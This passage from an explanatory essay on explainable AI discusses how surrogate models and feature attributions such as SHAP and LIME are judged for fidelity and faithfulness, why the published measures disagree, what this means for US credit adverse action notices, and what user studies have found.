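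However, the stroke list and the bail checklist were trained on what happened to patients and defendants, not on a forest's outputs. They would be good candidates to replace the forests, as Rudin recommends, but their accuracy doesn't show that they explain a forest. A surrogate has to match the outputs of $f$, and two models that are each right about 90% of people can disagree about 20% of them if they are wrong about different people. The methods that produced the two lists could also produce surrogates if someone trained them on a forest's outputs, as Bastani, Kim and Bastani did with a related method for learning rule lists.

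### Adding the user

In 2024, Páez proposed that fit is a three-place relation between a surrogate, its target and a user with a purpose. He rejected similarity and isomorphism (having the same structure), which are two-place relations that hold between a surrogate and its target regardless of who uses them, because a surrogate need not share its target's features or structure.

Páez takes part of this proposal from pragmatic theories of representation, according to which a tree represents a forest because somebody intends to use it that way. He grants the philosopher Tarja Knuuttila's point that such intentions don't explain how anyone can learn from a model. His own explanation is that a surrogate is valuable because it lets people use and manipulate the target successfully. Engineers similarly leave out variables that would make a model cumbersome without improving its accuracy enough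 to matter. Páez thinks this view gives developers a principled way to decide how complex a surrogate should be, even if it means sacrificing some accuracy.

The diabetes tree shows why the user matters. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, one branch lists several diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nails, and assigns a low risk of diabetes to patients with any of them. A physician told Bastani, Kim and Bastani that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with one of these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor, who might have recommended ways to prevent diabetes, while the others might not know they were at risk. The tree is equally faithful to the forest whoever reads it, but a developer can learn from this branch that relying on the forest would steer preventive care away from patients who need it, while a patient who read it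 as medical advice would learn something false.

Fidelity remains a matter of fact even when it depends on the user's purpose. The self-employed applicant's purpose makes the figure for people like her the relevant one, but only the model's outputs determine that this figure is 20%. A surrogate can also be accurate without resembling its target. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses James Nguyen's example of a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted. Anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from this photograph as from the ordinary one. Likewise, a tree that shares no structure with a neural network can support true conclusions about the network's decisions. Users' different questions are therefore a stronger reason for including the user than the lack of similarity between surrogate and target.

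Páez sets two conditions for a helpful toy surrogate. It must approximate the target's performance to a reasonable degree, and developers must test with users whether it is interpretable. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included user studies, so the second condition would be demanding in practice.

The condition should require similar outputs, because "performance" is ambiguous. The bail checklist performs about as well as the forest without being a surrogate of it. Páez's 2019 list is better because it includes disclosure, which the two conditions omit. The bank's tree could satisfy both conditions, with a fidelity of 96% and readers who understand it perfectly, and still mislead most of the self-employed.

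### Two kinds of idealisation

Páez also argues that surrogates fit neither of the two main types of idealisation in science. A Galilean idealisation is a distortion that makes a problem tractable, and scientists hope to remove it once their computers or mathematics improve. An Aristotelian idealisation strips away whatever makes no difference to the outcome and keeps only true causes.

Surrogates resemble Galilean idealisations in that people accept their distortions for practical reasons. Páez adds, in line with Rudin's argument, that a surrogate without any distortions would be the original model. The bank could still remove some distortions by growing a larger tree, but it keeps the tree small because of its readers' limitations. Better computers won't change those limitations, and the bank's computer already runs the full model.

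His reason for denying that surrogates are Aristotelian idealisations is more controversial. Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions have three benefits typical of good idealisations: they simplify the explanation, flag factors that make no difference, and focus attention on a particular causal pattern. Sullivan points out that a distortion of something that makes no difference can be worth keeping even when scientists can remove it. Physicists can correct the ideal gas law term by term, but at low pressure and high temperature the corrections are tiny, and leaving them out makes it clear that the forces between molecules hardly matter.

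Páez thinks surrogates cannot meet the Aristotelian standard because there are too many equally good ones.

### The argument from the Rashomon effect

The Rashomon effect, named by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate. Páez quotes Letham and colleagues' claim that interpretable models are generally not unique, and infers that surrogates have "no known ground truth to which they must respond". If he is right, nobody can say which features a surrogate should contain, and its value can't come only from matching its target.

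But Letham and colleagues were writing about models of data. Many different rule lists may predict strokes equally well, and the patients' records may give no reason to prefer one. A surrogate, however, models the black-box model. Sullivan separates how a black-box model idealises the world from how an explanation idealises that model, and the Rashomon effect that Letham and colleagues describe concerns the first. Once the bank has chosen a model, anyone with access can run an application through it and see whether the surrogate gives the same answer. The ground truth for the surrogate is the model's output, $f(x)$, which exists even if an applicant without access cannot find it out.

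A weaker version of the argument still holds. Suppose a model approves people only if they have a high income and low debt, and the bank wants a surrogate that checks only one condition. The surrogate could check either income or debt.

| Income | Debt | Applicants | Model | Income rule | Debt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 700 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High | High | 100 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
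| Low | Low | 100 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Low | High | 100 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each rule agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so we can't choose between them by their fidelity over the whole group. More queries would not help, because we already know exactly what the model does. They tie because the bank wants a surrogate with only one question, although one with two would match the model perfectly.

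The bank can break the tie by considering who will use the rule. Someone with a high income and a large debt needs the debt rule, since the income rule would lead her to expect approval, while someone with a low income and a small debt needs the income rule. For the 800 applicants with low debts, the income rule is always right and leaves out only debt, which never distinguishes one of them from another. The rule therefore meets the Aristotelian standard for them, so Páez is wrong that no toy surrogate can.

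Real extraction methods also produce more than one surrogate. Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per branch, an average of 52% of the corresponding branches were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the trees' outputs converge on those of a single ideal tree as the number of samples grows, so much of the variation may have come from limited sampling. They counted two branches as different even if one split patients at age 50 and the other at 51, so the trees' outputs may have been more alike than these figures suggest. Still, patients given different trees could have read about different risk factors.

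### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker developed a more detailed account of the relation between a model and its users in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She holds that scientists should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On her account, a model is adequate in a given instance if using it then achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

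The bank's tree gives the right decision for ten of the 50 self-employed applicants. It is adequate for any of those ten who only wants to know the decision, but inadequate for self-employed applicants as a type. A bank that sends out thousands of letters needs a tree that is adequate for a type of use.

On Parker's account, a model has to suit its target, its user, the method of using it, the background circumstances and the purpose, all at once. For example, a set of equations may be very accurate but fail as an explanation because its users can't pick out the information they need. An applicant might follow a decision tree easily with a loan officer beside her, but get lost when it arrives by post. Parker also describes a model that researchers used to compare flood and water policies for the Rhine delta. It had to be accurate enough to rank the policies and fast enough for the researchers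 to explore many of them within a five-year programme.

A purpose can include a restriction on how people achieve it, such as predicting something for roughly the right reasons. This would exclude the false rule that the bank refuses people from the north of the city, even for someone who only wants to predict the bank's decisions. Like Nyrup and Robinson's definition, Parker's account doesn't settle whose purpose should prevail, so a misleading letter could be adequate for a bank that only wants fewer complaints. In a later handbook chapter, Parker (2024) notes that what evaluators mean by quality affects whether they have to consider anything besides the relation between model and target. For example, a bank that equates quality with fidelity can ignore the letter's readers.

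Adequacy can also be hard to assess if the people who build a tool don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good way to evaluate scientific data when some people produce it and others use it. Explanation software could have the same problem, since a firm that sells it to banks may never meet an applicant. The firm can at least state what it has tested, so that a bank can compare this with what its customers need.

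### What a statement of fit should name

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of purpose-free explanations the most important misconception in research on explainable AI, and recommends fixing specific purposes so that researchers can evaluate methods objectively. For a surrogate, this means replacing a single fidelity score with a statement that names four things:

- **The inputs covered.** The bank should say whether its figure applies to all applicants or only to those with salaries, and whether it tested real applications or artificial ones.
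- **The question answered.** A surrogate can be right about a decision and wrong about how to change it. In the example with income and debt, the income rule correctly predicts a refusal for people with low incomes and high debts. It also implies that they would get the loan if they earned more, but the model would still refuse them because of their debts. Bastani, Kim and Bastani checked this kind of error by comparing answers from their surrogates with answers computed from the forest. The tree gave the right answer to all four questions they checked, and a rule list gave the right answer to three.
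- **The tolerated error.** This should allow for the size of the test. The linear surrogate was wrong about five of the 50 self-employed applicants, but with so few cases its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The bank can narrow this range by making up more applications from self-employed people and running them through both models.
- **The user and the task.** The statement should say who has to do what with the surrogate, and how well people like them did it in a test. How to score an attribution, which doesn't predict decisions, is a separate problem.

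For the bank's tree, the statement might be that loan officers can use it to predict the model's decisions about salaried applicants with fewer than one error in 100. The test supports this claim as far as the tree's errors are concerned, since the tree made none in 950 cases, but the bank would also have to check that loan officers read the tree correctly. The statement would add that nobody should use the tree for self-employed applicants or to advise anyone on how to get a loan. The bank would need a new statement whenever it retrained the model, because the tree might no longer match the model.

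## How faithfulness is measured and why the measures disagree

Anyone with access to a model can check a surrogate by comparing the surrogate's decisions with the model's. A feature attribution makes no decisions, so when SHAP assigns −0.35 to an applicant's credit score, it isn't obvious what that number should match. To measure its faithfulness, researchers have to decide what the number implies about the model, then alter some inputs and check whether the model behaves as implied. Researchers have made this decision differently, and their measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

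### Three measures applied to one model

A hypothetical bank uses a model to give each applicant a risk score and refuses those who score too high. The model adds 6 points if the applicant has a low credit score or a low income, and still only 6 if she has both. It adds another 4 points if her debts are high. One refused applicant has all three problems, so her risk score is 10.

One explanation of the refusal names her credit score and another names her debts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations like these, which pick out a set of features $R$ without scoring them:

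$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the original input, $x^{R}$ is the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input with those features removed. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only the features in $R$ are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when those features are removed, so higher is better.

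DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, so they could delete words. The bank instead removes a problem by replacing its value with that of a typical approved customer, who has none of the three problems.

| Feature named | Score with only this problem left | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with only this problem removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
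| Debt | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The credit score does better on sufficiency because it would add 6 of the 10 points by itself, but worse on comprehensiveness because her low income would add the same 6 points if the credit score were removed.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, applies to attributions:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-\left[s(x)-s(x-I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

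$I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the evaluator chooses. The attribution $\phi$ predicts that the score will fall by $\phi^{\top}I$, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. In the loan example, the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions for the problems the bank removes.

Suppose one attribution gives 0 to credit score, 0 to income and 4 to debt. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, average each feature's contribution over all orderings of the features. They give 3, 3 and 4, because they split the 6 points shared by credit score and income equally.

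| Problems removed | Actual fall | First attribution predicts | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Debt | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Credit score and income | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Credit score and debt | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Income and debt | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Even when everyone uses the same formula, the ranking of the two attributions can reverse depending on how many problems the evaluator removes at a time. Removing one at a time gives the first attribution an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values an infidelity of 6. Removing two at a time raises the first attribution's infidelity to 12 and leaves the Shapley values at 6.

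Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that each of the three measures can disagree with the other two. They construct a model with four features and three explanations of one output, and each measure ranks a different explanation first. The model is well behaved, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

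### The faithfulness functional

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write the measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. ("Functional" is a mathematical term here, for a rule that takes a function, such as the model, and returns a number.)

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\left[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\right]$$

The explanation is $e$. An evaluator has to choose the comparisons $\nu$, which determine the altered inputs to run through the model. She also needs an assessment rule $\ell$, which says what response counts in the explanation's favour, and an aggregation $\mathcal{A}$, which combines the results into one number. Together these choices make up a specification, $\Sigma$. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this way, and each rewritten version ranks every pair of explanations exactly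 as the original does. Five of them show the range:

| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the change in score accurately | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, set to baseline values | Sets with larger attributions produce larger falls | Correlation |
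| Comprehensiveness | The named features removed | The score falls a long way | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the named features removed | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the low-ranked features | The score hardly moves in either direction | Average |

The assessment rule can use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so the formula covers functional criteria but not mechanistic ones. For example, it cannot be used to test whether a neural network combines income and debt into an internal estimate of hardship before producing a score.

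### Why the requirement is incomplete

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because researchers share a concept of faithfulness that is too general to apply until someone fills in the details. They consider two other explanations: researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness, or they might all be trying to measure the same quantity, with different amounts of error. All eight measures compare an explanation with the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy, which counts against rival concepts. Estimation error alone can't explain the disagreement either, because the rewritten versions reproduce the originals exactly and the measures must therefore define different quantities.

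The formula allows only measures that rely on the model's scores, which weakens the evidence for a shared concept. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation has a rival concept, and none of the eight measures represents it. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as a possibility and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they examined.

They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the choice of measures. We can only call an explanation accurate if we know what it means, and "credit score" is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on the applicant's credit score, which is false in the example because she would still have had 10 points with a better score. It could also mean that her credit score was bad enough to bring most of the points by itself, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first statement and sufficiency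 tests the second, and both give the right answer. Jacovi and Goldberg identified a similar problem in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). They called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it with the causal story that people read into an explanation.

### Whether faithfulness depends on purpose

If this is right, applying a criterion requires specifying a user, even if the criterion doesn't mention one. An applicant who wants to know what to change should care whether the refusal depended on the named feature. A bank manager reviewing the lending policy may want to know whether a low credit score hurts an application by itself. They need different measures, and nothing in the model determines which to use.

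Once somebody has chosen a specification, however, the score no longer depends on the user. The comprehensiveness of "credit score" is 0 for everyone. Likewise, for surrogate fidelity, the user's purpose determines only which applicants to count, whereas for faithfulness it also determines what the explanation is supposed to mean.

This supports Páez's view that we can't judge explanations without considering what they are for, but explanations must still be true of the model. Suppose an explanation names the applicant's address, which the model ignores. Removing the address changes nothing, and keeping only the address leaves a score of 0, so the explanation does as badly as possible on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The choice of measure matters mostly for explanations that contain some truth about the model.

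Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility to readers and usefulness as separate qualities, and concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. But faithfulness and usefulness are partly related if the intended use helps determine what an explanation must represent faithfully.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, report the concern that developers who are free to choose a metric can pick one that makes their own method look especially faithful. A bank could do the same to make its letters look faithful. It would be more credible if it published its specification, and the reasons for it, before calculating any scores.

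### Inputs that could not occur

All these measures require altered inputs, and some alterations produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Deleting words from a sentence may make it ungrammatical, and covering part of a photograph creates a grey square. The model's score may then fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing part mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by removing the supposedly important features from the training data as well as the test data and retraining the network. The retrained network was trained on inputs with these gaps, but it is a different network, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the one that made the original decision.

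Haufe and colleagues identify a problem that arises even when the altered values look ordinary. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure rises with age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half her age, and that the disease adds 20. A model can then diagnose perfectly by subtracting half the patient's age from her blood pressure and reporting disease if the result is at least 110. A healthy 60-year-old has a blood pressure of 130, so her result is 100.

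A tester now changes the patient's age to 30 and leaves her blood pressure at 130. The result is 115, and the model reports disease. The tester concludes that age matters a lot, so an attribution that gives age a high score passes the test. But no 30-year-old in this example has a blood pressure of 130, since the healthy ones have 115 and the ill ones 135. If the patient were 30 and healthy, her blood pressure would be 115 and the model would still get 100.

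Haufe and colleagues call a variable like age a suppressor. It has no association with the disease, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from blood pressure. They report that gradients, LIME, counterfactuals, Integrated Gradients and common versions of SHAP can all assign importance to suppressors. Tests based on removing features don't expose this, because removing a suppressor does lower the model's accuracy. Replacing black boxes with simple models, as Rudin recommends, would not prevent the error, because a doctor could easily read the weight on age in this model and still mistake age for a risk factor.

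Haufe and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the prediction target. They call this the statistical association property. It tests an explanation against the process that generated the data rather than against the model, so an attribution can violate it and still be faithful if the model uses a feature, such as age, that is not associated with the target. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, while a doctor looking for risk factors needs an attribution that satisfies the statistical property. A regulator who finds a weight on sex or race needs to know whether the model is exploiting that information or cancelling it out, and she can't learn this from an ordinary attribution or from the statistical property.

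### Scrambling the network

Another check is based on the idea that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A network with random weights can no longer recognise anything, so a saliency map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly did, although they looked sharp and convincing. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without having learned anything about them. Haufe and colleagues note that researchers have often observed this resemblance since.

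Later work made the test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures could be due to the image tasks rather than the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that scrambling the layers near the output leaves strong signals from the earlier layers in place, so some similarity between the maps is to be expected. They also found that uninformative maps could score well. Random noise that changes whenever the weights do, for example, would pass. The test can therefore identify methods that need investigating, but passing it is very weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct.

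### What SHAP scores cannot tell an applicant

A large negative attribution for a low credit score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the score would help, though people often read attributions as this kind of advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the inference isn't valid in general, and that for many models the attribution is no better than a guess at whether the change would help.

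Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline data. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

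A model that uses only the credit score shows why the theorem holds. With one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose the model gives an applicant with a credit score of 580 a 30% chance of approval, and the average applicant a 50% chance. The attribution is −0.20. In one such model, the chance of approval could rise as the score goes up from 580, and in another it could fall. We can adjust each model's outputs for applicants far from 580 so that both averages are 50%. The attribution is then −0.20 in both models, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher score would help.

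The general result concerns any rule for inferring a model's behaviour from an attribution. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest success rate among models where raising the feature helps, and specificity its lowest success rate among models where raising it hurts. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time about every model of the first kind must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some model of the second kind.

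The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the baseline data include at least one training example outside the range she is asking about. The family of models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour she is asking about with almost any simple behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how a linear model behaves. The decision-tree models common in lending don't strictly meet the conditions, because their outputs move in steps. But the example with one feature would work just as well with steps, so this gives lenders little reassurance.

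The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they depend only on the model's behavior near the input. They are reliable for small enough changes to the input, but an applicant usually wants to know about larger ones.

This result is a worst-case limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution without knowing more about the model, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which few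 people would want to do in practice, so the table results are more relevant to a loan applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output can't change too abruptly, enough queries will reveal whether a feature matters. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect a model that is sensitive to a feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but an applicant with one specific question needs far fewer.

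SHAP is still faithful in at least one sense, since the −0.20 is the exact difference between the applicant's output and the average. It misleads her only if she takes it as a prediction of what would happen if she changed something. So Bilodeau and colleagues want researchers to define the task before they choose a method.

Haufe and colleagues would turn this into a procedure. They complain that researchers tend to invent an algorithm and then look for uses. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never said which features LIME should highlight, so LIME in effect defines the importance it measures. Researchers would instead start by finding out what information stakeholders need and expressing that need as a formal problem. They would then design a method to solve the problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right answer. They would leave robustness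 and other refinements until last.

We can prove mathematically that a method solves the stated problem, but not that the problem is the one people care about. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts from several fields work with stakeholders to formalize the problem. In some settings, the law already defines part of it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

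A US lender that refuses a consumer's application must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

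The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requires faithfulness, so the lender can't give a plausible reason that the model didn't use, even if the applicant would find it helpful. The lender must also disclose the actual reason even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car.

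In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions made with complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In April 2026 it amended other parts of the same regulation, including its treatment of disparate impact (CFPB, 2026), but Shanklin and colleagues report that lenders must still give reasons. States also bring cases. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student lender that used algorithmic underwriting, had sent inaccurate and non-specific notices. Earnest denied the allegations and settled (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025).

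Shanklin and colleagues examine a method for choosing which reasons to give in the notice. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values then assign each factor a share of the difference in risk between the two, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

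In Shanklin and colleagues' example, an applicant has a short credit history, high utilisation (she uses much of her available credit), a delinquency (a missed payment) and several recent credit inquiries. The risk score is in log-odds, where a higher number means a greater probability of default. Short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything without the other. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

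To calculate the Shapley values, we switch the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, in every order. History gets the full 4 when it comes after utilisation and nothing when it comes before. These cases are equally common, so history averages 2, as does utilisation.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if the applicant corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
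| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries, but correcting either of the omitted factors would help the applicant more than correcting either of the two named. If she needed her risk to fall by 3.5 to qualify, lower utilisation alone would be enough, while a clean payment record alone would not. And if the lender had the wrong figure for her utilisation, nothing in the notice would prompt her to check it.

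Ranking the factors by the last column of the table doesn't solve the problem. The notice would then name history and utilisation, and correcting both would lower her risk by only 4 points, because they account for the same 4 points. Correcting the delinquency and the inquiries would lower it by 5.5. The rule also fails for the model described earlier, which adds 6 points for a low credit score or a low income. Correcting just one of them wouldn't lower the risk, so the rule would give both a value of 0.

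The measures of faithfulness also disagree about the notice:

| Reasons named | Fall in risk without these two (comprehensiveness) | Risk from these two alone (higher means better sufficiency) | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Delinquency and inquiries are the best pair by sufficiency and by Shapley values. Utilisation and delinquency do better on comprehensiveness, and an applicant deciding what to correct would probably prefer a notice naming them. Replacing utilisation with history would give the same scores, but utilisation seems more helpful to name because she can pay off a credit card sooner than she can lengthen her credit history.

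The regulation doesn't specify which notice is right. The CFPB allows a lender to identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. For a scorecard, Shapley values calculated against the average applicant are the gaps between an applicant's points and the average points, so they lead to the same reasons as the CFPB's second example. When history and utilisation matter only in combination, neither has separate points to compare with an average, so it is unclear what another method's results would have to be similar to.

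The choice of reference profile is also partly open. Suppose a refused applicant has a credit score of 610 and debts of $15,000. If the reference is an excellent customer with a score of 780 and debts of $12,000, her credit score may look like the main problem. If it is someone who barely qualified with a score of 620 and debts of $8,000, her debt looks like the bigger problem. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing standard, because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of approval. The CFPB's first example supports their argument, but its second doesn't, because the average of all applicants may be far from that standard.

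The number of reasons matters too. The regulation sets no limit, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a notice with four reasons would name every factor and avoid the dispute. The applicant still wouldn't learn that correcting one of the first two is enough, because a US lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. By contrast, the Court of Justice suggested in its GDPR ruling that people be told how different data would have changed the result.

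These notices were meant to help applicants improve, but according to Shanklin and colleagues, legislators also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. A list of the largest factors is poorly suited to reducing discrimination. If a model used a prohibited characteristic and it ranked fifth, a notice with four reasons would leave it out, and an auditor would have to test the model directly to find it.

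## What experiments with users have found

A lender can calculate faithfulness scores for an adverse action notice without showing it to anyone, but to find out whether the notice helps people, researchers have to give it to some of them and see what they can do afterwards. Several well-known experiments of this kind, from 2017 to 2021, tested decision trees, saliency maps and similar methods on fairly small models. More recently, researchers have turned to explanations that language models write.

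### Turning understanding into a score

If understanding is an ability, researchers can measure it by giving people a task and scoring their answers. The common tasks differ mainly in what researchers compare the answers with.

| What participants do | What their answers have to match | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a surrogate | The surrogate | Pragmatic |
| Predict the model's output for a new input | The model's output | Pragmatic and functional |
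| Predict how a change to an input affects the output | The model's output for the changed input | Pragmatic and functional |
| Spot the model's mistakes | The truth about the case | Pragmatic |
| Make a decision with the model's help | The truth about the case | Pragmatic |
| Rate the explanation for clarity, satisfaction or trust | Nothing | Pragmatic |

A loan officer who could predict every decision of the bank's model would score perfectly on a test of predicting outputs. She might still miss a bad decision, because recognizing one requires knowledge of borrowers as well as of the model. None of these tasks applies a mechanistic criterion, since people can predict outputs correctly from a description that misstates how the model computes them.

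### Reading a surrogate

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* reports an experiment in which 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about two surrogates for the diabetes forest, a decision tree with 31 nodes and a rule list. On average they did better with the tree, although it was much larger. The difference was clearest on a question that required them to notice that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% did, while 91% correctly answered the matching question about the tree. A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if", so readers can apply a rule only after checking that none of the earlier ones applies. Patients may find the tree harder to read than these students did.

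The tree also had higher fidelity to the forest than the list did, so it did better on both the functional score and the human test. The experiment's second problem involved a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The tree's lead in fidelity was especially large there, but the students did not do significantly better with it than with a set of separate rules. Fidelity and student performance need not agree, because the students' answers were checked against the surrogate, not the original model.

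How well someone can predict a model from a surrogate depends on both. Suppose the decisions are yes or no, the surrogate agrees with the model on a share $F$ of cases, and a reader interprets the surrogate correctly in a share $R$ of them. If her misreadings are equally common whether or not the surrogate is right, her accuracy about the model is

$$A=FR+(1-F)(1-R)$$

The last term covers the cases where she misreads a wrong answer and ends up right by luck. A surrogate with 96% fidelity that people misread 30% of the time gives an accuracy of 68%, while one with 88% fidelity that people misread 5% of the time gives 84%. A bank that chose between them by fidelity alone would send its customers the less useful one.

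### Predicting the model's outputs

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps only slightly improved people's predictions of an image classifier's outputs. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a neural network would label seven photographs as containing a cat and seven others as containing a horse. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's outputs, and some participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly and people without them 55.1%, a difference of less than one photograph in 14.

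The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what they thought the network was sensitive to, features that a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the lists from people with maps and 55% of the lists from people without them. But brightness and contrast can also affect the output, and a map of important pixels doesn't show them. Every group overestimated the network's accuracy. Participants predicted that it would be right 67% of the time, but it was right about only six of the 14 photographs (43%), and they predicted fewer than half of its errors. The researchers had chosen to include many errors and leave out photographs where the network correctly reported nothing, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

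Prediction tests can also give misleadingly good results. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who sees one for the test case can copy it. If the model is usually right, a participant can also do well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment that prevented both. They gave no explanations for the outputs that participants had to predict, and they made correct and incorrect outputs equally common. They also tested participants before and after showing them explanations.

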